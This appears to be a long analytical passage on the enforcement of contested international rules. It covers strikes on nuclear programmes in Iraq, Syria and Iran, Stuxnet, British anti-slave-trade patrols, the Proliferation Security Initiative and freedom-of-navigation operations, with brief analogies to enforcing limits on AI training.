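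Many American officials later credited the raid on the Osirak reactor with keeping Iraq from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Whether they were right depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and the estimates Reiter collected differ by a factor of 25.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
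| French estimate | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli estimate | about 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2½ months |

The times in the last column come from simple division. Five kilograms is enough only for a very sophisticated bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build, so the real times would have been longer.

The estimates also assume that nobody would have noticed the plutonium production. To make enough for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, falsify the operating records and use far more fuel than research requires. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France controlled the fuel supply. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, warned that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it had for a few months after an Iranian air raid in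 1980. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the Osirak raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq's earlier effort had been drifting, with political support that was "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, because leaving would have revealed what Iraq was doing.

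Tamsett argues that the raid did delay an Iraqi bomb. Without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and it had not solved the supply and engineering problems by 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing the bomb, which would have delayed them on either route. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

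Scholars still dispute how much of a weapons programme Iraq had before the raid. Reiter repeats a claim that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but it comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several former colleagues and inspectors consider unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq wanted Osirak for the expertise it would need to run a larger reactor without safeguards. If so, Israel had good reason to be suspicious but overestimated how urgent the threat was.

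Reiter has the better argument on delay. The raid probably gained little time, and it moved Iraq's work from a site full of foreign technicians to places outsiders did not know about. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some Iraqi facilities escaped American bombs during the 1991 war partly because the United States was unaware of them. The war and the inspections the Security Council imposed afterwards ended the programme.

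### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft heavily damaged a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. Syria belonged to the NPT but had not told the IAEA about the site. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush recalled in his memoirs that he refused because he expected "severe blowback" if he attacked a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification. Israel gave no justification either, and did not officially admit to the raid until 2018.

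Few leaders condemned Israel, but their silence is hard to interpret. Some observers took it to mean that governments secretly welcomed the raid. However, Syria claimed that the building had nothing to do with nuclear work, so it could hardly ask the Security Council to defend its right to a reactor. Israel had also made no claim for governments to reject, even if they might have objected to the use of force.

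Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency at the time of the raid, complained that nobody had given it the evidence beforehand. Inspectors could have used that evidence to demand access while the reactor was still standing.

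Al-Kibar is the strongest evidence that an attack can delay a nuclear programme, since nobody has produced evidence that Syria built another reactor. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that is close to mastering the technology may give up or try again. One that has already mastered it can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb.

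### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had infected the controllers of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Stuxnet changed their speed until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Around the end of 2009 Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service.

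Journalists have traced the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it or offered a justification. The operation came closer to enforcing an existing international decision than any of the air strikes. Iran was an NPT party, and since 2006 the Security Council had required it to stop enriching uranium. The Council had authorised sanctions but had not authorised sabotage.

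American officials privately estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the centrifuges and that its output soon recovered. Iran stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to Natanz, but it did not admit them there after the bombing of 2025. Sabotage that nobody admits to can avoid this kind of damage to the treaty, but it does little to show other states what will happen if they break the rules.

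### Iran, 2025

By June 2025 Iran's nuclear programme was much larger than Iraq's or Syria's had been. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers had capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the cap. The IAEA calculated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, as well as larger amounts at lower levels, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. If enriched further to about 90%, the 60% material would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's yardstick.

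On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing before they could (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). On 22 June the United States joined in and struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow.

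Israel said that Iran could soon build a nuclear weapon and that Israel had to remove a threat to its survival. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. But three months earlier, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, which makes it hard to argue that an Iranian attack was imminent. The leaders of the G7 rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's attack as a violation of Iran's sovereignty.

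The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They left the enriched uranium unaccounted for, though Trump claimed that they had completely destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. Within two weeks of the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

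### Iran, 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A war that begins by killing a country's leader is about much more than a nuclear weapons treaty, but supporters of the strikes cite the nuclear programme as their reason. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the American weekly The Jewish Press, argues that Iran provoked the strikes by stockpiling enriched uranium and refusing to account for it.

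Iran's uranium stockpile was real, but Iran's refusal to report on it explains only the second campaign of strikes, because the refusal began after the first. Until June 2025 inspectors could measure the declared uranium, which is why the International Atomic Energy Agency can give its weight to a tenth of a kilogram.

The physical damage from 2026 is less clear. About a month into the war, Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported one strike on Natanz and at least three projectiles near the Bushehr nuclear power station. By November, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that attacks during the war had again hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

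Inspectors visited Bushehr in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% are still at one site, but does not know how much survived in total. It has never inspected the new plant at Isfahan and cannot confirm exactly where it is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex where Iran stored some of its 60% uranium, and satellites have photographed vehicles moving nearby.

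Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 28 October that since June 2025 the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. This is the best evidence that the strikes delayed Iran's programme. So far, it also counts against Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 warning that attacking a state as advanced as Iran could speed up its path to a weapon. But satellites show little of what happens underground. Uranium enriched to 60% has already been through most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. The delay could be many years or much less, and nobody outside Iran can measure it.

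Tehran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that they could return only once the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met, and he suspected them of wanting to assess how well American weapons had worked. Two weeks later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the UN nuclear agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). In September President Masoud Pezeshkian had offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

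### Which programmes do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they felt highly threatened by the other side. The threat of retaliation and the prospect of international condemnation did not deter them. If attacks enforced the norm against proliferation, they should instead fall mainly on states that break it.

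Fuhrmann explains that the strongest sources of this fear are a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the state that wants the bomb. All attacks on states without nuclear weapons targeted undemocratic ones, although several democracies also considered or built nuclear weapons. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors despite suspicions about them, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other. The replication database FORRT, in its entry on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, records that another team obtained the same result for violent conflict using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation.

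Condemnation may restrain some governments even if it has no clear effect across the whole data set. Bush gave the lack of a public justification as a reason not to bomb al-Kibar. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared that other countries would condemn it.

Breaking the NPT is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a state a target. Iraq's Osirak reactor was under safeguards when Israel bombed it in 1981. In the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr plant, which West German companies had begun building to generate electricity. Israel, India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and nobody bombed their reactors to stop them, though Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. The lesson for other governments is to avoid having powerful enemies, which the NPT does not require.

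A coalition would follow the same pattern if it struck State C's AI data centre but ignored an ally that exceeded the same training limit.

### Did the attacks deter anybody else?

There is little sign that the attacks deterred other governments from seeking nuclear weapons, though the evidence is one-sided because a government that quietly drops the idea of a bomb leaves few traces. Syria began building al-Kibar about 20 years after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Reiter argues that Iraq, North Korea and Iran responded to the Osirak raid by dispersing and hiding their facilities. The KGB taught Iraq to mask heat from its factories and to fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the structure standing. Eslami now says that Iran built its underground sites because the United States and Israel had threatened to attack.

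North Korea's experience gives other governments a reason to finish a bomb quickly. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactors, but officials thought the likely military losses too high and settled for an agreement. The North announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Nobody has attacked its nuclear sites. Iran stayed in the treaty and did not build a bomb, and its enemies have attacked it in two wars. Admitting inspectors did not protect it, though it might have fared better had it answered all their questions.

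In 1988, after each had considered attacking the other's nuclear installations, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to do so. The agreement made war over a reactor less likely but did nothing to prevent proliferation, and both countries tested nuclear weapons openly ten years later.

It is too early to tell what governments have learned from the attacks on Iran. Some may conclude that a bomb programme invites attack, and others that only a finished bomb offers protection. The second conclusion is more likely in states that already have enrichment technology and a hostile neighbour.

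### The treaty and its inspectors

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution, which passed with 23 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. The vote shows that most of the board still expects a state to honour its safeguards even after an attack. China and Russia argued that the referral had no legal basis, and China has also said that the strikes severely damaged the non-proliferation system.

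In 2006 a similar referral led the Council to order Iran to halt enrichment and, when it refused, to impose sanctions. This time Russia and China can veto any measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the new referral an "exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The strikes are only one obstacle to Council action. Russia's war in Ukraine had already divided the Council, and its members also disagree about whether the old sanctions, which European governments restored in 2025, are in force. According to Tehran Times, Iran wrote to the Council on 2 December that the resolution behind the sanctions had expired in October 2025.

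Iran claims that the attacks caused its breach. The board made its original finding the day before Israel's first strike, so the claim is wrong about that finding, but it is largely right about the loss of access since then. Iran can also complain of unequal treatment. In 1981 the United States joined in condemning an attack on a state whose safeguards were in order, but now it is one of the attackers and can veto any condemnation. Such complaints can grow into disputes about the norm itself, as happened with the International Criminal Court.

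The attacks also gave states a new reason to distrust inspections. Iran's mission in Vienna said in November that its enemies could use the inspectors' information to choose targets. The concern has some basis, since inspectors learn where a state keeps its most valuable equipment and material, although it is also a convenient argument for a government with something to hide. An agreement on AI training would have the same weakness. Testers would need to know where State C's chips are and how much power they draw, and State C would be reluctant to tell them if it expected a rival to bomb the building.

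Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty altogether. In March 2026, a group of legislators introduced a withdrawal bill, which would also need approval from the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation (The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026)). Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, called membership meaningless because it had not protected Iran from attack. Another legislator submitted a new proposal in September, after the referral, and the deputy speaker said parliament would consider it (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)).

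Iran was still a party to the NPT in early December. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the same committee, said in September that it would not withdraw, on the instructions of more senior officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal before then could harm the country, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). His reasoning resembles Jafar's advice to Saddam in 1981, and if Iran's leaders share it, they are staying in the treaty for cover. But Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated, also in September, that Iran would not build nuclear weapons, while warning that it might still leave the NPT (Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). Without inspectors at the enrichment sites, other governments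 can do little to check which man describes Iran's policy.

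## Have naval patrols and interdiction coalitions made contested rules last?

States can enforce a disputed rule at sea with less violence than in raids like those on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear sites, which use force on another state's territory. They can stop ships that carry a forbidden cargo (interdiction) or sail through waters that another government claims to control. Britain stopped slave ships for about sixty years, and since 2003 the United States has led a coalition against shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The US Navy also regularly crosses waters where it considers a coastal state's claims unlawful.

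Complaints about unfairness have damaged other norms, so it matters whether the enforcer obeyed the rule itself, visibly made sacrifices to uphold it, and sought other states' consent.

### Britain seizes ships without permission

Parliament banned the slave trade for British subjects in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. Britain therefore gave up more than any other country before it asked others to stop.

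The Royal Navy and licensed privateers were soon seizing foreign slave ships too. Helfman (2006) recounts that Robert Thorpe, chief judge of the British court at Freetown in Sierra Leone, supplied the legal theory. He held that slavery violated natural law, so Europeans could buy slaves in Africa only in their own state's colonies, and only if a treaty with Britain recognised their right to do so. Under this theory, the navy could seize the ships of any other slave traders. London had not clearly told him to go this far.

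The government paid captors £40 for each man they freed, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. This made the work attractive to people who cared little about slavery. Governors of Sierra Leone sent armed expeditions to plunder trading posts, and merchants in Freetown rigged the auctions of captured ships. The authorities bound some of the freed Africans to local employers as "apprentices" for up to 14 years. Thorpe himself protested that this was a new form of slavery.

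The Freetown court condemned more than 200 Spanish ships, and merchants in Havana hired an agent in London to complain. In October 1815 a senior British judge advised the government that no English court had ever accepted a right to seize Spanish slave ships. The seizures had brought Portugal and Spain into negotiations, and both agreed by treaty to restrict the slave trade. But Britain could not defend the seizures, and had to pay Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 for their losses.

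The case of a French ship, *Le Louis*, settled the law. In March 1816 the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* stopped the ship off the coast of what is now Liberia. Its crew resisted and killed eight of the British, and three of the French died, according to the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies. The Freetown court condemned the ship, and its owners appealed. The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the slave trade and that the owners came to court with bloodstained hands, according to the High Court of Admiralty's report of the case, *Le Louis*.

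Sir William Scott overturned the condemnation in December 1817. He held that a state may search foreign ships only in wartime, unless they are pirates. The US Supreme Court later adopted this rule in a case reprinted in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*. Scott had no sympathy for the slave trade, but he told Britain that it could not prevent a suspected injustice "by committing an actual injustice".

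The European powers condemned the slave trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. *The Laws of War, Affecting Commerce and Shipping* quotes Scott's reply that such a declaration, however eminent its signatories, could not override the established law of nations. Most AI red lines have a similar status today and give nobody a right to board a ship or enter a data centre.

### Treaties and mixed courts

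After Scott's judgment, Britain could lawfully search foreign ships in peacetime only with their governments' permission. In 1817 and 1818 Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands signed treaties with Britain that allowed searches and created mixed commissions, which were courts with judges from both countries. These courts could condemn a ship and free the enslaved people on board, but they had to hand the captain and crew to their own government. Nobody could appeal the courts' rulings.

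The mixed commissions heard more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871 and freed almost 80,000 people, according to Martinez's *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*. In their busiest years they may have dealt with one in every five or six slave ships. The most useful feature for a modern coalition is that the enforcer no longer judged its own cases. A similar court for an AI agreement could decide whether a seized cargo of chips was bound for State C's laboratory.

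The treaties against the slave trade covered only the ships of states that had signed, so traders could evade them by changing flags, much as chip smugglers now route cargoes through third countries. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did little to stop traders from using its flag until 1862. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

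Stronger states could also withdraw their consent. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but a decade later French anger at British boardings led to a long dispute between the two governments, and in 1845 Britain accepted the suspension of the agreement. Many in France and the United States suspected that the patrols were a pretext for controlling the seas.

### What the campaign cost Britain

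The campaign's expense and death toll are the best evidence against this suspicion. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it took about 1.8% of British national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and they call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

Very little of that money went on enforcement. Patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income a year. The largest losses came from giving up the slave trade (0.55%) and from lower exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies (0.54%), whose sugar growers had to compete with rivals still importing slaves. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. The total is rough because it depends on what Britain would have earned otherwise. The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table also add up to 1.95%, not the 1.78% they give. Even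 so, obeying the rule clearly cost Britain far more than enforcing it.

At their height, around 1850, the patrols still occupied more than 14% of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. They analysed parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that moral conviction was the main reason for supporting the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape also find sincere motives, but trace them to a religious movement that wanted to reform British society.

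Britain's sincerity did not make its campaign popular abroad. By the late 1840s, the British minister in Rio de Janeiro reported that Brazil's political parties were "alike in their hatred of us". An enforcer that makes a visible sacrifice can show that it is not simply seeking profit, but this does not persuade people who expect the rule to ruin them.

### Force against Portugal and Brazil

When treaties did not work, Britain went back to acting alone. An act of August 1839 allowed the Royal Navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's agreement. Portugal gave way in 1842 and signed a stronger treaty.

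Brazil was a harder case because it was the largest market for enslaved Africans. In 1826 it agreed to make the trade illegal within about three years, in exchange for British recognition of its independence from Portugal. Brazil's parliament passed a ban in 1831, but Brazilians described such laws as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see". More than 750,000 enslaved people arrived illegally between 1831 and 1850, according to the historian Leslie Bethell in *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*.

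In March 1845 Brazil gave notice that the mixed commissions would cease the next day, according to the preamble to the British act in *Legislation on the slave trade*. The act, named after the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, declared the Brazilian slave trade piracy and sent captured ships only to British courts. Aberdeen claimed to be enforcing Brazil's promise of 1826. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) says he cared at least for "the façade of legality".

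The trade still grew, and imports reached 60,000 people in 1848. In 1850 Lord Palmerston, again foreign secretary, ordered the navy to seize suspected slavers inside Brazilian waters and ports. British ships and a Brazilian fort exchanged fire at Paranaguá in July. On 4 September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time its officials enforced it. Imports fell to 3,278 people in 1851 and below 1,000 in 1852. The last known attempt to land slaves was in 1855.

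The attacks in Brazilian ports came very close to war, and Kaufmann and Pape call them a short war. They would be unlawful today, even as a countermeasure against a treaty breach, because they involved force.

Britain chose its targets partly by their strength. It passed acts letting its navy seize Portuguese and Brazilian slave ships, but it made concessions to France and waited until the American Civil War for the United States to accept searches. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and their colleagues found that relative power shaped this dispute.

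### How much did force achieve?

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Gwee and Tan judge the patrols only modestly effective, although they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The two findings are compatible because Kaufmann and Pape include the pressure that made Brazil and Cuba enforce their own bans. Catching ships at sea did much less than forcing governments at their destinations to act.

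Historians still disagree about why Brazil's government acted to end the slave trade in 1850. Bethell calls the British incursions "largely responsible" in *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*. Brazil had no organised abolitionist movement then. But he notes that the government had become strong enough in the 1840s to defy the slave owners, and that the slave market was temporarily glutted. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, agrees that British pressure was central but gives more weight to the skill of Brazil's leaders.

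Others point to resistance by enslaved people. In January 1835 about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, revolted in Salvador. Graden argues in *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* that memories of this revolt and later conspiracies made politicians fear bringing in more Africans. Needell replies that planters bought more Africans than ever in the following years, so they can hardly have been terrified of them. Graden answers that planters put quick profits ahead of safety, and adds that the appearance of British warships encouraged resistance.

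The timing favours Bethell and Needell. Fear of revolt had existed for 15 years while slave imports rose, but imports collapsed within months of the attacks on the ports. British force alone does not explain why the collapse lasted. Brazil had also passed a ban under British pressure in 1831, but its government was unable or unwilling to enforce it. In 1850, Brazilian police and magistrates enforced the new ban.

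When an MP asked Palmerston in March 1865 to repeal the Aberdeen Act, he replied that the slave trade to Brazil would then resume without limit, according to Hansard. Parliament repealed the act in 1869, and the trade did not resume. By then Cuba had also stopped importing enslaved people, the United States had abolished slavery and Brazil's emperor wanted gradual emancipation, so traders had few opportunities left. Slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888.

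The right that Scott denied in 1817 eventually became law. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it of slave trading. Britain's campaign helped get states to stop defending the trade, but governments wrote the right of search into general law only long afterward, when few of them had anything to lose by it.

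### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 the United States faced a problem much like Scott's. Spanish forces, working with American intelligence, stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea to Yemen. No treaty forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship deliver its cargo. Helfman compares the case with Thorpe's seizures and notes that the enforcing states turned to negotiation after both.

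President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Eleven countries published its Statement of Interdiction Principles that September. Participants agree to share intelligence, tighten their laws and stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials to or from states and groups "of proliferation concern". They are to search suspect ships that fly their flag or enter their ports and territorial waters, seriously consider letting others board their ships, and refuse overflight to suspect aircraft.

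The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is not a treaty and has no secretariat. Its principles require participants to act within national and international law, so they create no new right to board ships. Boarding a ship on the high seas still normally requires the consent of its flag state, the country where it is registered.

The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest shipping registries. Under its 2004 agreement with Liberia, the United States may presume consent if it receives no reply within two hours of a request. The right is formally reciprocal, so Liberia could ask to board American ships. Helfman observed in 2006 that none of the agreements then in force authorised the boarding state to confiscate what it found.

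A flag state's consent also does not guarantee a boarding. In 2011 an American destroyer intercepted the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize that officials suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to a boarding, but the North Korean captain refused, and the Americans did not force their way aboard. Surveillance and publicity still led the ship to turn back to North Korea.

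The most famous seizure linked to the PSI took place in October 2003, when the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. At Germany's request, the ship's owner diverted it to Italy, where officials removed the parts. In December Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. American officials presented this as a success for the PSI, but John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, later said that the operation had been separate from the initiative. Libya had also begun secret talks with Britain and the United States that March, so the seizure may have hastened its decision without causing it.

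Governments have published little about interdictions under the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, spoke of 11 successful efforts in nine months but gave few details. Governments keep interdictions secret to protect their sources and to avoid embarrassing the states that help. Historians can count cases in the court records of the mixed commissions that tried captured slave ships, but nobody outside the participating governments can check what the PSI has stopped.

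More than 100 states have endorsed the interdiction principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, including Russia in 2004. China and India have not, and China has questioned whether interdictions are legal. Endorsement is a weak measure of support because it commits a government to very little. Still, the growth in endorsements shows that an American initiative could become widely acceptable once it relied on consent.

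The rules around interdiction have become firmer. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by non-state groups and to control related exports. The resolution does not authorise interdiction, after China objected to the term in an earlier draft. A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on crimes against shipping, in force since 2010, made it an offence to transport such weapons and set up procedures for boarding with the flag state's consent. The Council went further in its sanctions on North Korea. From 2009 it called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas, again with consent, and in 2017 it required them to seize some ships in their ports.

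The exposure of Khan's network and North Korea's nuclear tests probably contributed as much to these measures as the PSI did. The measures closed part of the gap that the *So San* had revealed, mainly for shipments involving North Korea or non-state groups.

Unlike Britain, which abolished its own slave trade in 1807, the United States has kept its nuclear weapons while trying to stop others from trading in them. The phrase "of proliferation concern" also lets participants decide whose shipments to stop. The United States has spent little on the PSI, which mostly uses ships, police and customs officers already at work. The initiative has lasted more than 20 years partly because it requires little of its members. A coalition against State A's drones could organise in the same way, but it would still need State A's suppliers or their flag states to cooperate.

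### Sailing through disputed waters

Freedom-of-navigation operations differ from interdiction because the enforcer uses a right that another state denies. The United States began its programme in 1979. Its diplomats protest against maritime claims they consider excessive, and its warships or aircraft then operate as if the claims had no effect, because long silence can legally count as acceptance.

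To challenge a maritime claim, a patrol ship has to act in a way that contradicts that particular claim. A coastal state controls a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it as long as they keep moving and carry out no military activities.

| Claim | What the warship does | What this contests |
|---|---|---|
| Warships need permission for innocent passage | Crosses the territorial sea without asking | The need for permission, but not the territorial sea itself |
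| A reef that is under water at high tide has its own territorial sea | Manoeuvres or holds a drill within 12 miles of it | The existence of any territorial sea there |
| A line drawn across a wide gulf makes everything behind it internal waters | Operates behind the line as on the high seas | The line |

A patrol's legal purpose can become unclear when the ship's conduct, or the official description of it, does not fit the rule being defended. In October 2015 the destroyer *Lassen* passed Subi Reef, a Chinese-held outpost in the South China Sea, and American officials called the voyage innocent passage. Critics objected that this could imply a Chinese territorial sea around the reef. In May 2017 the *Dewey* sailed close to nearby Mischief Reef and held a man-overboard drill, which a ship on innocent passage should not do.

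The clearest case of a withdrawn claim involved the Soviet Union, which allowed foreign warships innocent passage only in certain sea lanes, none of them in the Black Sea. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. In September 1989 the two governments agreed that all warships have a right of innocent passage without notice or permission, and the Soviet Union amended its rules. In return, the United States said it did not intend to send warships on innocent passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. American ships had made the dispute urgent, but it was settled by a bargain between two navies that both wanted to move freely.

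Libya claimed the whole Gulf of Sidra in 1973. American forces shot down two Libyan jets there in 1981 and sank Libyan vessels in 1986, yet Libya never withdrew the claim. China has not withdrawn its claims in the South China Sea either, and in November 2024 it drew baselines, the lines from which states measure their territorial waters, around the disputed Scarborough Shoal. In 2012 Vietnam began requiring warships to give notice instead of getting permission, but it is not known how much American voyages influenced the change.

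Governments gave up several other excessive claims through the law of the sea convention. Brazil, for example, cut its territorial sea from 200 miles to 12 in 1993, after joining the convention, which offered coastal states exclusive economic rights out to 200 miles. Those rights gave governments most of what they had wanted from the larger claim, and so a reason to drop it that naval patrols could not provide.

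Defenders of the operations say they are meant to keep a disputed claim from becoming accepted law, whether or not the claimant backs down. By that test they have done better, since the United States and many other governments still reject China's claims. But a written protest also preserves a state's legal position, and it carries less risk. In September 2018, for example, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near another reef in the South China Sea. Unlike a protest, the voyages add evidence that the United States will use the right it asserts, which reassures governments that could not safely challenge China themselves.

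The United States has partly bound itself to the maritime rules its navy enforces. In 1983 Ronald Reagan promised to respect other states' maritime rights as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea describes them, and in 1988 he extended the American territorial sea to 12 miles while recognising innocent passage through it. The navy also challenges claims by friendly states, including Japan, South Korea and India, which makes it harder to dismiss its freedom-of-navigation programme as a campaign against rivals. But the Senate has never approved the convention, so China can object that the United States is enforcing a treaty it has not joined.

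## Does a Security Council mandate change how publics and states respond?

A Security Council mandate should weaken complaints like China's, because the target cannot easily dismiss a measure as one country's policy if that country's rivals have let it pass. Governments act as if such approval matters. According to *Coercion through IOs*, the United States obtained the endorsement of the Council, NATO or both for almost every intervention in the years after 1990, although it could have fought most of these wars without asking.

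### What approval might add

A mandate's plainest benefit is legal, because outside self-defence only the Council can make an attack on another state lawful. Chu (2025) explains in *Social Cues* that people may prefer lawful policies out of respect for law, or because breaking it damages their country's reputation. A mandate can also remove obstacles inside allied governments. Irish law, for example, has long required a UN mandate before the government sends more than a dozen soldiers on an operation abroad, though the government has been trying to drop that condition.

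Approval may also reassure other governments that the enforcer's aims are limited. The theory behind this claim treats the Council as a pact among great powers. In this view, people look to the Council mainly to judge whether an attack will destabilise the international system or set the powers against one another, and less to learn whether it considers the cause just. A resolution is evidence that the enforcer is staying within bounds the other powers accept.

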